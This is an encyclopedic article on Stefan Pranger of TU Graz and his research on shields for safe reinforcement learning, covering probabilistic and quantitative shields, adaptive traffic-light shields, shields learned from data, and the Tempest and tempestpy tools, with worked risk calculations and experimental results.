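# Stefan Pranger: career and research on shields for safe reinforcement learning

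## Stefan Pranger's career and the idea of a shield

Stefan Pranger is a computer scientist at Graz University of Technology (TU Graz) in Austria. He works on the safety of reinforcement learning (RL), the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. The agent has to try actions to learn where they lead, and some of them may do damage. Most of Pranger's papers deal with shields, which restrict or correct an agent's actions while it runs to keep the chance of breaking a stated safety rule low or zero. He is also the main developer of Tempest, a software tool that computes shields from a model of the agent's surroundings.

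### Career

In June 2026, the profile page *Stefan Pranger* at TU Graz's Institute of Information Security (ISEC) listed Pranger as a PhD student in formal methods, the field that uses mathematical proof to establish that hardware and software meet their specifications. He belongs to ISEC's Trusted AI group and holds a bachelor's degree and the title Diplom-Ingenieur, the Austrian counterpart of a master's degree in engineering. His profile doesn't name a doctoral supervisor. He seems not to have taken his final doctoral examination by early July 2026. TU Graz's list *Doctoral Examinations (Rigorosen)*, which covers his faculty from spring 2022 until then, has an entry for his co-author Edi Muškardin in 2024 but none for him.

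Pranger joined the institute in 2022, when it was still called IAIK, according to IAIK's older page *Stefan Pranger*. He had already worked on the institute's projects as a master's student and co-authored four papers, two of them as first author. ISEC counts two of the conferences among the best in the field. The profile doesn't give the four titles, but at least three papers fit the dates. The earliest is *Run-time Optimization for Learned Controllers through Quantitative Games* (2019), whose six authors are listed alphabetically, with Pranger last, in the bibliography of *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (2022). The other two, both from 2021, are *Adaptive Shielding under Uncertainty*, for the American Control Conference, and the paper that introduced Tempest. Pranger's name comes first on both, so these are presumably the two first-author papers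 mentioned in the profile.

At the institute he assists in a bachelor course on logic, which runs every summer term, and he advises master's students. In one topic on offer, ISEC's *TEMPEST*, a student chooses an algorithm for constructing strategies, implements it in the tool and tests it, either as a project or as a thesis of at least 60 pages. According to the description, Pranger and the other developers want Tempest to become a leading synthesis tool (one that constructs a correct controller automatically from a specification) and to be easy to use in RL.

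TU Graz's research portal entry *Stefan Pranger* lists one stay abroad, at Radboud University in Nijmegen from 2 to 7 April 2023, and four talks. He spoke on "Easy-to-Use Shield Synthesis for RL with Tempest" on 18 July 2023. On 13 December 2024 he gave a conference talk, "Test Where Decisions Matter: Importance-driven Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning", about a paper of the same name at NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences. He and Bettina Könighofer gave an invited talk, "Shielded Reinforcement Learning", on 27 March 2025, and he gave a workshop talk, "Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning", on 4 and 5 December 2025.

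### Collaborators

Two researchers in Graz have shaped this work from the start. Könighofer, an assistant professor of formal methods and machine learning, co-wrote every paper listed on Pranger's institute profiles. According to her biography for the 2026 Scala Workshop, she received her doctorate from TU Graz in 2020 under Roderick Bloem and led a Trusted AI group at the company LAMARR Security Research before joining the faculty in 2023. Bloem co-wrote the 2019 and 2021 papers, one from 2022 and a 2025 review, but neither of the two NeurIPS papers. In June 2026 the Austrian Science Fund awarded Könighofer €1 million over five years for a project on the runtime verification of AI that builds on her shielding work, according to ISEC's *FWF ASTRA Award for Bettina Könighofer* (2026).

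Other co-authors joined for particular problems. Martin Tappler worked with Pranger on shields for changing environments, shields for environments without a ready-made model, and the testing of trained agents. *Automata Learning meets Shielding* (Tappler, Pranger and colleagues, 2022), also co-written by Kim Larsen of Aalborg University, deals with environments that lack a model. Nils Jansen worked on the adaptive shields of 2021 and on the review *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025), which appeared in *Communications of the ACM*, a general magazine for computer scientists. Hana Chockler co-wrote the paper on testing. The Graz group worked with researchers in Brno and Munich on *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026), which addresses how to explain a shield to a human user.

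Pranger was also one of the 23 authors of the report on QComp 2023, a competition for quantitative verification tools. ISEC's page *Bettina Könighofer* lists two papers from 2026. One presents tempestpy, which makes Tempest available to RL users. He wrote the other with Könighofer, B. Ramsauer and O. Hofmann for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. It applies RL and constraint solving to the assembly of molecules, and its title suggests that safety is still part of the problem.

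### His research position

Pranger describes his main interest as safety assurance for systems of several agents in probabilistic environments. On his profile, he describes his approach as "computing lightweight monitors and shields to enforce correctness during runtime" while preserving as much of the system's performance as possible. He contrasts this with offline verification, which he calls expensive and which tries to prove, before a system is switched on, that it behaves correctly in every situation. He also calls testing incomplete, as it runs the system only in selected situations and can miss failures in others.

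The contrast is real but needs some qualification, because a shield also requires a proof-like computation, much of which usually happens before the agent starts. The designer of a shield, however, analyses a model of the agent's surroundings, not the agent itself. This is much less work when the agent is a neural network with millions of parameters that training keeps altering. Könighofer makes the same point on her own page, where she says that the shielded system meets its specification although nobody has analysed the program inside it. Pranger did not give up on testing either, and his 2024 paper with Chockler and Tappler is about how to do it better.

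Pranger's papers use "safety" in a narrow, exact sense, meaning that a system must not violate a property that a designer has written down. Neither his profile nor the 2025 review addresses the wider risks of AI, such as a loss of human control over advanced systems.

### Reinforcement learning and Markov decision processes

An RL agent repeatedly observes the state of its environment, chooses an action, and receives a reward and a new state. From this experience it learns a policy, a rule for choosing an action in each state. The aim is usually to find the policy with the highest expected return. The return is the sum of all rewards along a run, with later rewards often counting for less.

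The agent must explore to learn, and exploring is dangerous because an agent that has never driven off a ledge has no data about ledges. If accidents are punished with negative reward, the agent must still have some accidents to learn from the punishment, and even after training nothing guarantees that it will avoid them. Könighofer and colleagues sort the existing remedies into three kinds. Some researchers shape the reward so that safe behaviour earns more of it. Others add a separate cost function that the agent has to keep within limits. Shielding takes the decision away from the agent wherever safety is at stake, and it is the only one of the three that their review credits with formal guarantees.

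Proving a guarantee requires a model, which in this literature is normally a Markov decision process (MDP). Rieder and colleagues define an MDP as a tuple ⟨S, s₀, A, P⟩: a finite set of states S, an initial state s₀, a finite set of actions A, and a function P that gives the probabilities of the possible next states for each action in each state. These probabilities depend only on the current state and the action, not on how the agent reached that state.

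For example, a robot might move across a grid of icy tiles, some with holes. The tiles are the states, and the four compass directions are the actions. Because of the ice, a step north usually moves the robot north but sometimes sideways, and P gives the probability of each outcome. Once the robot's policy is fixed, only chance determines what happens, and the MDP becomes a Markov chain, in which every event has a definite probability.

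Probabilistic model checking computes such probabilities from a model and a property written in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what happens over time. A typical safety property is that the agent must not enter a hole within 30 steps. Because the policy has usually not been fixed yet, the model checker can calculate the best and worst cases over all policies. In this example, the best case is the lowest probability of falling into a hole that any policy could achieve, and shields are based on this value.

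The shield's model can be much smaller than the agent's actual environment. Könighofer and colleagues give the example of a delivery drone that must not hit buildings. Air temperature and the parcel's address may matter to the drone's task, but they don't affect collisions, so the model can omit them. A model with fewer features has far fewer states, so a model checker can analyze safety even when the complete task would be too large for it, and the neural network handles the rest.

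### Where shields come from

The idea of a shield is older than its use in machine learning. In 2015 Bloem, Könighofer, Robert Könighofer and Chao Wang proposed shields for reactive systems, which are hardware or software, such as a controller chip, that run without a fixed end and keep responding to inputs with outputs. The shield watches the outputs and changes one only when it would otherwise break the specification. *TEMPEST* (Pranger, Könighofer and colleagues, 2021) keeps this conception and describes a shield as a reactive system that enforces a specification on another system while interfering with it as little as possible.

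The first work on shielded RL followed in 2018, again co-written by Bloem and Könighofer. These first-generation shields give absolute guarantees. They treat the environment as an opponent that always picks the worst possible outcome, and they allow an action only if the agent can stay safe afterwards whatever the opponent does. The probability of an outcome makes no difference, so on the icy grid a shield blocks a step with a one-in-a-million chance of ending in a hole just as it blocks a step straight into one.

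This worst-case view is too strict for many applications. A drone in shared airspace can never rule out that another aircraft will behave wildly and hit it, so it might have no permissible action. In 2020, Jansen, Könighofer, Sebastian Junges, Alex Serban and Bloem proposed probabilistic shields, which tolerate a limited amount of risk. Rieder and colleagues build on this version, and the definitions below follow theirs.

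The 2025 review notes a similar idea in supervisory control theory, which Peter Ramadge and Murray Wonham set out in the 1980s. In that theory, a high-level controller may disable certain actions of the controllers beneath it. The review also credits Nathan Fulton and André Platzer with independently inventing a related method. They used a theorem prover and worked with continuous motion, whereas Bloem's group used games and model checking on a finite set of states. The general idea of a supervisor with a veto therefore predates the Graz group's work. The group contributed a way to construct such supervisors automatically from a specification and later applied them to learning agents.

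### Pre-shields and post-shields

A shield can act before or after the agent chooses an action. A pre-shield gives the agent a list of allowed actions in each state, and the agent picks from that list. A post-shield checks the action the agent has chosen and, if it isn't allowed, replaces it with one that is.

Whether a pre-shield or a post-shield is more practical depends largely on the learning algorithm. Some popular algorithms, including proximal policy optimisation and deep Q-learning, have "masked" versions that take a list of forbidden actions as an extra input. A pre-shield is simple to install with these versions, and the agent still chooses among the safe actions. Without a masked version, a pre-shield can be hard to add. A post-shield works with almost any agent because it only overwrites the agent's output.

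Könighofer and colleagues warn, however, that a careless post-shield can harm learning in two ways. First, if the shield keeps overwriting the agent's choices, the agent explores less of its environment, and more slowly. The shield can reduce this problem by substituting the allowed action closest to the one the agent chose, or the agent's second choice if the algorithm ranks its options. Second, the learning algorithm may credit a reward to the wrong action. If the robot chooses north, the shield sends it east, and a reward arrives, the algorithm has to credit east, because crediting north would teach the agent something false about a step it never took.

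The agent can still learn well under either arrangement. As long as the shield's rules stay fixed during training, the environment and the shield together form another MDP with fewer effective choices. An algorithm that provably converges to an optimal policy on MDPs will therefore converge to the best policy the shield permits. That policy may collect less reward than the best unshielded one if the highest rewards lie on a dangerous route.

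### Risk and threshold

A probabilistic shield needs a number for each action in each state. Rieder and colleagues call this number the risk and define it in two stages for a horizon of h steps.

The risk of a state s is the lowest probability, over all policies, that a violation occurs within the next h steps. It measures how dangerous the state is for an agent that from now on thinks of nothing but safety. If the property is already violated in s, the risk is 1. The risk of an action a in state s follows from the risks of the states to which the action can lead:

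risk(s, a, h) = Σ P(s, a, s′) · risk(s′, h − 1)

The sum runs over all next states s′. Each term is the probability of reaching s′ multiplied by the lowest achievable probability of a later violation from there. Unless a state is already unsafe, its risk equals the risk of its least risky action. Each definition therefore depends on the other, and a program can compute both by starting from a horizon of zero and increasing it one step at a time.

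The horizon is finite so that risk can be used to tell good actions from bad ones. Suppose even the most careful policy has a 0.1 per cent chance of an accident at every step. The probability of at least one accident is then about 63 per cent over 1,000 steps and 100 per cent over an unlimited run, where every action would have a risk of 1. A designer can instead set h to the length of the mission or the expected life of the battery.

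The threshold is the highest risk at which the shield still allows an action. The designer chooses this value, which the mathematics does not determine.

Back on the ice, let the robot stand on a tile from which it can go north or east, and leave the horizon out of the notation. North leads into a hole with probability 0.1 and otherwise to a tile of risk 0. East never leads straight into a hole. It takes the robot to a tile of risk 0.02 with probability 0.95 and to a worse tile, of risk 0.2, with probability 0.05. The two risks are:

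risk(north) = 0.1 · 1 + 0.9 · 0 = 0.1

risk(east) = 0.95 · 0.02 + 0.05 · 0.2 = 0.019 + 0.01 = 0.029

Stepping east is safer, even though it never takes the robot to a completely safe tile and stepping north usually does. The table shows the consequences for three thresholds.

| Threshold | Actions on the pre-shield's list | Result with a post-shield if the agent chooses north |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | north and east | the robot goes north |
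| 0.05 | east | the robot goes east |
| 0.01 | east, as a fallback | the robot goes east |

At a threshold of 0.1, north just passes, because the definition allows a risk equal to the threshold. At 0.01, neither action passes, so strictly speaking the shield allows nothing, but the robot must still act. Rieder and colleagues follow a common convention and have the shield allow only the least risky action, which here is east. The alternative is a fixed emergency action such as braking or landing, provided that the machine has one and that it really is safer. When the shield falls back on east, the threshold no longer limits the robot's risk, which is 0.029 despite the limit of 0.01.

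The robot can also end up in this position under a higher threshold. At 0.05, the shield lets it go east, and one time in twenty it slides onto the tile of risk 0.2. Even the safest action there carries that risk, so every action exceeds the threshold and the fallback takes over. The risk of 0.029 for going east already includes this possibility, weighted by its probability, so allowing the move was not a mistake. That figure assumes that the robot takes the safest way out from the bad tile, and the fallback makes it do so for as long as every action remains above the threshold.

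## Shields for performance and for environments that are not fully known

On the icy grid, the shield overrules the robot to keep it from falling into a hole, which would break the safety rule. A traffic-light controller that keeps cars waiting longer than necessary breaks no such rule. Each bad decision adds some delay, which a later good one may make up for. A shield meant to improve such a controller therefore needs another way to decide when a correction is worth making. It also needs an accurate model, and traffic is hard to model because an accident on a motorway can quickly change the flow through a whole district. Pranger and his co-authors worked on both problems between 2019 and 2022.

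### Weighing performance against interference

*Run-time optimization for learned controllers through quantitative games* (Avni, Bloem and colleagues, 2019) describes a quantitative shield, a post-shield that balances two costs. The performance cost measures how badly the system is doing, for example how long the queues are. The interference cost measures how much the shield intervenes. In the simplest version, the interference cost is 1 for every command the shield changes and 0 otherwise, so its average is the share of commands changed. A designer can also set the cost to 2 for each further change in a row, which encourages short interventions.

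A weight λ between 0 and 1 combines the two costs:

total cost = λ · interference cost + (1 − λ) · performance cost

The shield minimises the long-run average of this total. Suppose changing one command would lower the later performance costs by 4 altogether and have no other effect. The change would subtract 4(1 − λ) from the total and add λ, so it is worthwhile if λ is below 0.8. Designers set λ higher when they trust the controller more.

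The same idea helps with requirements that something good eventually happens, such as a drone reaching its destination. At no point has the drone definitely failed, so a shield may intervene too early. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* suggests the idea as one way to decide when to intervene. In *Fairness Shields* (2024), each decision the shield changes carries a penalty, and the shield minimises the expected total penalty while keeping a biased decision-maker within a fairness limit.

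### The controller as an opponent

To find the best shield, a designer has to assume something about the controller's next commands. Avni and colleagues treat the controller as a black box and assume the worst case, in which it acts as the shield's opponent in a stochastic game. In each round, the controller issues a command, the shield keeps or changes it, and chance determines the next state. The controller's objective is to maximise the expected long-run average cost, and the shield's is to minimise it.

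The state of a junction records the number of cars waiting on each of the four roads, up to a cut-off. With a cut-off of 5, a queue of 12 cars counts as 5. A green light for north and south removes one car from each of those queues. Each road then gains either one car or none, and the basic model treats the 16 possible combinations as equally likely.

In such games, both players have optimal strategies that depend only on the current position. The shield is therefore a table with one entry for each combination of state and command, plus a little memory if the cost rules depend on past events. Within the model, the average total cost cannot exceed the value of the game, whatever the controller does. This bound is not guaranteed at the real junction, because Avni and colleagues assume nothing about how closely the model matches it.

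They also concede that a hostile controller is a crude assumption, since controller and shield usually have similar aims. The assumption also requires a lot of computation. No known algorithm is guaranteed to solve these games in polynomial time, although the method they used, which repeatedly improves a strategy, tends to finish after a few rounds.

### Experiments with learned traffic lights

Avni and colleagues tested their shields in the traffic simulator SUMO. They trained a neural network for about an hour and a half to control two junctions and gave each junction a copy of the same shield, designed to balance the north-south queues against the east-west queues. The shield's table had 2,592 entries and took up about 60 kilobytes, compared with 3 megabytes for the network. Computing the shield took minutes.

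When the weight λ was low, the shield interfered often and traffic got worse, because a simple table directs cars less well than a trained network. Above about 0.5, the shield never acted. At 0.4, it shortened the total waiting time even in the kind of traffic the network had trained on, which the team had not expected. For most values of λ, the shield changed well under 10 per cent of the commands. The benefit was larger in a simulated rush hour, which the network had not seen in training. For this test, the team penalized the shield more for cars waiting on the busy north-south road, and waiting times fell for most values of λ below 0.7.

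In another experiment, the team trained several controllers on traffic in which between 65 and 90 per cent of the cars crossed the city on the main road. Without a shield, the controller trained at 90 per cent beat the one trained at 65 per cent in every setting, even in 65 per cent traffic, which a designer could hardly have predicted. The shield considerably reduced the gap between the best and the worst controller, so the choice of training data mattered less.

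In the most striking case, a controller ran well for about half of a simulation and then left the main road on red permanently, until traffic froze across the city. A shorter test would have missed the fault. A shield kept traffic flowing by changing only 20 commands. All of this evidence comes from one simulator and from controllers the team had trained with a deliberately simple procedure, so it is unclear how much a shield would improve a first-rate controller.

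### From a game to an MDP

In *Adaptive Shielding under Uncertainty*, Pranger, Bloem and colleagues (2020) dropped the assumption that the controller is hostile. Their model includes the controller's current command in the state and gives each possible next command an estimated probability. Only the shield makes choices in this model, so it is an MDP instead of a game. The shield still minimises a weighted long-run average of penalties for poor performance and for interference, but it is optimal only if the controller behaves as the model predicts.

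In return, the computation is much faster. The table gives the times the team measured for a junction of four roads, with a limit of 900 seconds.

| Cut-off for each queue | Stochastic game | MDP |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.5 s | 0.063 s |
| 6 | 14.3 s | 0.079 s |
| 9 | 632 s | 0.158 s |
| 10 | over the limit | 0.224 s |
| 30 | over the limit | 15.5 s |

At a cut-off of 9, solving the MDP takes one four-thousandth of the time needed to solve the game, and the team found that shields from the MDP performed as well as those from the game. Part of the difference in time comes from the software, since Tempest later solved the traffic game much faster.

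### Updating the shield while it runs

Computing the shield takes a fraction of a second, so it can be repeated during operation, which makes the shield adaptive. Pranger and colleagues keep two models. The larger one has no limit on queue length, so it has infinitely many states. The smaller one is an abstraction with cut-offs, from which the model checker Storm computes the shield.

While the shield runs, a monitor records what happens after each action and updates the probabilities in the larger model. At fixed intervals, the program checks whether any queue has grown past its cut-off and, if so, raises the cut-off to the longest queue it has seen. It then builds a new abstraction, computes a new shield and starts using it immediately. To save work, it could skip this step when a statistical test on average queue lengths finds no change in traffic.

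The program computes the probabilities from counts. For each action in each state, it keeps one number for every possible next state, and the probability of a next state is its number divided by the sum of these numbers. After each observation, the program multiplies all the numbers by a discount factor below 1 and adds 1 to the number for the state that followed. Older observations therefore count for less, which is useful if traffic patterns change.

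Pranger and colleagues work through a small case. One car is waiting in the north, one in the south, two in the east and two in the west, and both controller and shield choose green for north-south. If each queue can shrink by one, stay the same or grow by one, there are 3⁴ = 81 combinations of queues. The controller's next command can take two values, which makes 162 possible next states. All 162 numbers start at 1, so each state has a probability of 1/162, or about 0.006. Now the two cars in the north and south drive off, no others arrive, and the controller keeps its command. With a discount factor of 0.9, the number for this outcome becomes 0.9 + 1 = 1.9 and the other 161 become 0.9. The new estimate is:

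1.9 / (161 · 0.9 + 1.9) = 1.9 / 146.8 ≈ 0.013

One observation has roughly doubled the estimated probability, while each of the other outcomes stays near 0.006.

The discount factor also limits how much past data the estimates reflect. If it is 0.9, the counts for one action in one state eventually add up to about 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10, as if the program had recorded only ten outcomes. In the traffic simulations the team used 0.3, so the sum settles near 1.43 and the latest observation makes up about 70 per cent of the estimate. A shield with this setting adapts quickly to changes but has no reliable figures for rare events. In the traffic simulations, other discount factors changed the waiting times only slightly, and the penalty for interfering had more effect.

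### Adaptive shields in traffic

The team ran three simulations in SUMO. In one, the controller at a single crossing gave each direction 20 seconds of green in turn. After 500 one-second steps, the share of arriving cars on the east-west road rose to 65 per cent. Long queues built up without a shield, and adding one cut the total waiting time by orders of magnitude.

The shields didn't improve performance immediately. All cut-offs started at 3, so the model treated queues of 3 and 11 cars as the same and underestimated the benefit of a correction. Shields with a high penalty for interference did not intervene until several updates had raised the cut-offs. By the end of the run, the cut-off for the eastern queue had reached 11 or 14, depending on the penalty, and all the shields performed equally well.

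Pranger and colleagues next simulated traffic on part of Helsinki's road network. They blocked a section of the highway from step 1,000 to step 6,000, so drivers had to take smaller roads. Six junctions had shields, two on the highway and four on side roads, and each shield had information only about its own junction. Waiting times were again orders of magnitude shorter than with unshielded lights. Because the shields are local, the computation for each one stays small however many junctions a city has.

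These gains look large partly because the comparison is easy. A controller with fixed 20-second phases cannot respond to traffic, and the Helsinki controller was optimised for an open highway. The team left tests with state-of-the-art learned controllers to future work.

In the last simulation, the shield gave priority to buses, which the controller had not been instructed to do. Buses waited less but traffic as a whole waited longer, and the penalty for interference determined the balance between the two. Avni and colleagues had found the same trade-off in 2019. In both cases, the designer added a function to a finished controller without retraining it.

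None of these traffic shields guarantees that cars will not collide. They minimise an average penalty over an unlimited run, which a single event does not affect. A one-time penalty of 1,000 units for a collision would add 1 unit to the average over 1,000 steps, but only 0.001 over a million. A designer could get around this by applying the penalty again at every step after a collision, but these shields penalise only queues, waiting times and interference.

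### Learning the model from the agent's experience

The adaptive shield estimates probabilities, but its designer must know in advance which states can follow which. Tappler and colleagues dropped this requirement and returned to safety in the strict sense. Their agent starts in an unknown environment without a useful shield. It explores for several episodes and records its observations and actions. A program learns an MDP from these records, Tempest computes a shield from the MDP, and the agent continues under that shield. Its new records go into the next model.

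The learning algorithm, IOAlergia, first arranges the records in a tree, in which records with the same beginning share a branch. It then merges nodes if a statistical test finds no difference between what happens after them. The frequencies on the remaining branches become the probabilities of the MDP. Before building the tree, the program strips the records down to what matters for safety. In the experiments, it kept the type of ground under the agent and which of the four neighbouring tiles were pits, but not the agent's position. Experience on one tile can therefore help the agent on a distant tile with the same ground and the same neighbours.

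During training, the team's model represents an action that the agent has never tried in a given state as changing nothing. The shield therefore does not single the action out as dangerous, and the agent can try it and learn what it does. For the final shield, used after training, the team proposes assuming instead that every untried action leads to a violation. Making this assumption from the start would block exploration.

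Tappler and colleagues tested the method on 24 slippery gridworlds, made up of three layouts in eight sizes each. The agent earned 100 points for reaching the goal and lost 100 for falling into a pit. It trained for 30,000 episodes and received a new shield after every 1,000, and the team repeated each experiment 30 times. The shield looked two steps ahead and allowed an action if its probability of avoiding a pit was at least 95 per cent of that for the safest action. The safest action always passes this relative threshold, but the agent may take a large risk where even that action is dangerous.

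The results depended on the layout:

- In the zigzag worlds, slippery tiles lie beside pits on the direct route. The shield made hardly any difference in the three smallest worlds. In the fourth, shielded agents began to reach the goal after about 7,000 episodes and unshielded agents needed about twice as long. In the two largest, unshielded agents still did not reach it consistently after 30,000 episodes.
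- In the worlds with slippery shortcuts, shielded and unshielded agents did equally well at every size, perhaps because the pits lay farther from the best routes.
- In the largest world with walls, shielded agents reached the goal consistently in all 30 repetitions after about 18,000 episodes, which unshielded agents failed to do in 30,000. The shield also prevented many falls.

Shielding helped most in the walled worlds when the learned model was much smaller than the grid. In the three smallest worlds, the model had more states than the grid had tiles, and the shield barely helped. The zigzag results varied widely. In the largest world, some shielded agents still often fell into pits at the end of training, possibly because their models had missed something relevant to safety.

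These shields compute probabilities that are exact only for the learned model. IOAlergia's models approach the true environment as the amount of data grows without limit, but there is no guarantee for any finite amount. Early accidents are also unavoidable, because the shield allows everything for the first 1,000 episodes and the agent has to fall into some pits before the model can contain any. Tappler and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot enforce absolute safety, but in most of the worlds it led to faster learning and, as a result, fewer accidents.

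### Later work on uncertain models

Both the adaptive and the learned shields use a single estimate for each probability, regardless of how many observations it is based on. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) lists learned shields among the methods that relax the need for a known model, and states that safety can be proved only if the model's accuracy is formally guaranteed. Two other papers from 2026 replace the single estimate with an interval that narrows as more data are collected.

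*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) is by Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, including Nils Jansen and Kim Larsen, who had worked with Pranger on the earlier papers. Their method assumes that the possible transitions are known and learns their probabilities while the agent trains. If the risk of an action is estimated to lie between 10 and 30 per cent and the limit is 20, a cautious shield blocks it and an optimistic one allows it. The cautious shield cannot tell a dangerous action from an unfamiliar one, and by blocking both it keeps the agent from collecting the data needed to distinguish them. The team therefore lets the agent ignore the shield in the 5 per cent of steps in which it explores at random. In a test where the agent had to collect rewards near a gravity well, 99.2 per cent of episodes ended in a violation after training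 without a shield, compared with 3.9 per cent with the adaptive shield. The average reward fell from 30.35 to 8.27.

In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues provide the guarantee missing from the earlier work. They choose the intervals so that all of them contain the true probabilities with a stated confidence, 95 per cent in the experiments, and compute the shield for the worst case within them. They prove that, with at least this confidence, every policy the shield allows meets the safety limit in the real environment. In their tests, shields built from single estimates often failed to meet the limit when data were scarce, while the interval shields met it. With too little data, however, the intervals were sometimes so wide that no shield could satisfy the limit. The method used up to 20,000 samples for each action in each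 state. These samples have to come from a simulator or from earlier runs, which the shield does not protect.

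## Tempest and tempestpy: computing shields and the limits of their guarantees

Tempest, which computed the shields for the learned models, is an open-source extension of the model checker Storm that Pranger and colleagues released in 2021. It adds algorithms for stochastic games between two opposing teams of players and turns a game's solution into a shield.

### From a model to a table of actions

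The user supplies a model and a property. The model, written in the language of an older tool called PRISM-games, lists the variables (the positions of two robots, say), the players, and the actions with the probabilities of their outcomes. The property is a single line of text, such as this one from the 2021 paper:

`⟨PreSafety, γ = 0.9⟩ ⟨⟨shield⟩⟩ Pmax=? [G<=14 !crash]`

This specification defines a pre-shield that allows an action only if the agent can still avoid a crash for the next 14 steps with a probability of at least 0.9. G stands for "globally", meaning at every step, and the exclamation mark means "not". The name in double brackets marks the team that tries to stay safe, and all other players work against it.

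The 0.9 is an absolute threshold on the safety value, which is 1 minus the risk, so it corresponds to a risk of 0.1. A designer who writes λ instead of γ gets a relative threshold, which Tempest multiplies by the best safety value available in the current state. Suppose the two best actions in a dangerous state have safety values of 0.6 and 0.55. An absolute threshold of 0.9 rejects both, but a relative threshold of 0.9 requires only 0.9 · 0.6 = 0.54, so both pass even though either may well end in a crash.

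Tempest outputs a shield as a table. For a pre-shield, each row lists a state and its allowed actions with their safety values. In a sample computed with an absolute threshold of 0.8, a robot in one position may go east, with a value of 0.9, or west, with a value of 1. For a post-shield, each row pairs every action the agent might choose with the action to carry out. Tempest can also compute quantitative shields, for which the property specifies a long-run average cost instead of a threshold.

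### Tests of speed

Pranger and colleagues tested Tempest on a warehouse in which a robot works among other robots. The floor plans ranged from 2 × 3 to 20 × 3 shelves and the models from 5,184 to 186,624 states. Tempest computed a controller that carries packages from the entrances to the exits, a safety shield against collisions (with a horizon of 14 steps and a relative threshold of 0.9), and a quantitative shield that sends the robot on a detour when the penalty for waiting at a blocked corridor becomes too high. PRISM-games stopped with an error when computing the package controller. It did compute safe controllers comparable to the safety shield, but took longer than Tempest. On the traffic-light game of 2019, Tempest was orders of magnitude faster than the original program. The team reported only computing times, not how well a shielded robot would do its job.

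A broader comparison followed in *Tools at the Frontiers of Quantitative Verification* (Andriushchenko, Bork and colleagues, 2024), the QComp 2023 competition report, which Pranger co-wrote. It timed several tools on 16 stochastic games. Tempest was faster than PRISM-games on almost all of them when both stored every state individually. Tempest solved a game with 1.4 million states in 12.9 seconds, while PRISM-games reached the ten-minute limit. PRISM-games can also store states symbolically, in a compressed form that describes many states at once. In this mode it was faster than Tempest on most of the larger games and solved one with 17 million states in under two minutes, which Tempest could not solve in ten.

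The report also listed Tempest among the tools that do not strictly guarantee a correct result. This was a more serious shortcoming than its speed, because Tempest is meant to guarantee safety.

### Sound results for games

The shortcoming lay in value iteration, the method Tempest used to solve games. It computes risks by extending the horizon by one step in each round. With a horizon of 14 steps, the computation is complete after 14 rounds. Without a horizon, the program has to stop at some point, usually when a round hardly changes the estimates. They may then still be too low, whereas a safety guarantee needs an upper bound, as Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025) point out in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*.

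A hypothetical example shows how far off the estimate can be. A robot is stuck on a tile, and at each step it has a one-in-a-million chance of sliding into a hole and an equal chance of sliding to safety. One of the two eventually happens, so its risk of falling into the hole is 0.5. The first round of value iteration gives 0.000001. If the program stops as soon as a round changes the numbers by less than 0.00001, it reports this figure, and a shield would treat the tile as almost perfectly safe.

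A method is sound if its result provably lies within a stated distance of the true value. Interval iteration, for example, computes a second estimate that starts too high and decreases, and it stops only when the two estimates are close together. Tempest already had sound methods for MDPs but not for games, which are the models a designer needs for worst-case guarantees. Pranger and Könighofer (2026) added sound methods for games in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, and the software now uses sound methods by default for both kinds of model.

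### tempestpy

The main subject of that paper, a June 2026 preprint that ISEC lists for the ISoLA 2026 symposium, is a Python library called tempestpy. Most RL researchers work in Python, but Tempest ran from the command line. Anyone who wanted a shield had to install Tempest, write code to read its tables and connect the result to the training program. Pranger and Könighofer consider this a main reason so few RL researchers have used shields. Tempestpy works with Gymnasium, a standard interface between learning algorithms and simulated environments.

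The user provides a model and a property such as `Pmin=? [F<=15 "unsafe"]`, which stands for the lowest probability of reaching an unsafe state within 15 steps. Tempestpy uses them to compute the risk of every action in every state once, before training starts, and stores the results in a table. The shield then applies a threshold to these stored risks. If four actions have risks of 0.01, 0.2, 0.04 and 0.5 and the threshold is 0.05, the shield gives the learning algorithm the action mask "yes, no, yes, no".

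The table has rows for the states of the model, but the agent receives observations from its environment. The user therefore writes a function that translates each observation into values for the model's variables. In the simplest case, the function copies the agent's coordinates. If the model is coarser than the environment, the function has to round, for example by mapping a position of 3.7 metres to cell 3. A mistake in this function would make the shield use the wrong row, and the model checker could not detect it because the function is not part of the model.

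For algorithms that don't accept masks, tempestpy offers a post-shield, and the user decides how it replaces a forbidden action.

The user of the library still has to write a model. Pranger and Könighofer make this easier for one family of environments, the small grid worlds of the MiniGrid library. Their extension, MiniGridSafe, adds tiles on which the agent slips, actions that sometimes repeat, and other figures that follow a list of tasks, such as walking to a given tile or following the agent. A single command translates such a world into a readable model. If the world contains other figures, the model is a game in which they act as opponents. Otherwise, it is an MDP. Because the world and the model match by construction, the user needs no translation function. For a real robot, somebody still has to write the model.

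### Two grid-world experiments

Pranger and Könighofer tested the whole procedure in two of these worlds. They compared the same learning algorithm with and without a shield and averaged the results over five runs.

The first world has slippery, tilted tiles near lava. On these tiles, the agent has a 0.1 probability of slipping north or south, depending on the tilt. It earns 1 point for reaching the goal and loses 1 for falling into the lava. Agents with shields at thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001 kept their distance from the lava and collected high rewards early in training, with few falls. The unshielded agent also learned to collect a reasonable reward but kept falling into the lava throughout training.

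The remaining falls are consistent with the theory, since both thresholds allow some risk. Even a 1 per cent chance of a fall per episode would lead to about ten falls in 1,000 episodes.

In the second world, the agent has to reach the goal without being caught by an adversary. The adversary patrols a fixed route, but Pranger and Könighofer modeled it in the shield as an opponent that may make the worst possible move for the agent. They set the threshold to 0. The shielded agent kept clear of the adversary and quickly learned to reach the goal. The shield handled avoidance, the harder part of the problem, so the agent only had to learn the way to the goal. The unshielded agent never learned to avoid the adversary effectively. Its reward stayed low, and it was still being caught regularly at the end.

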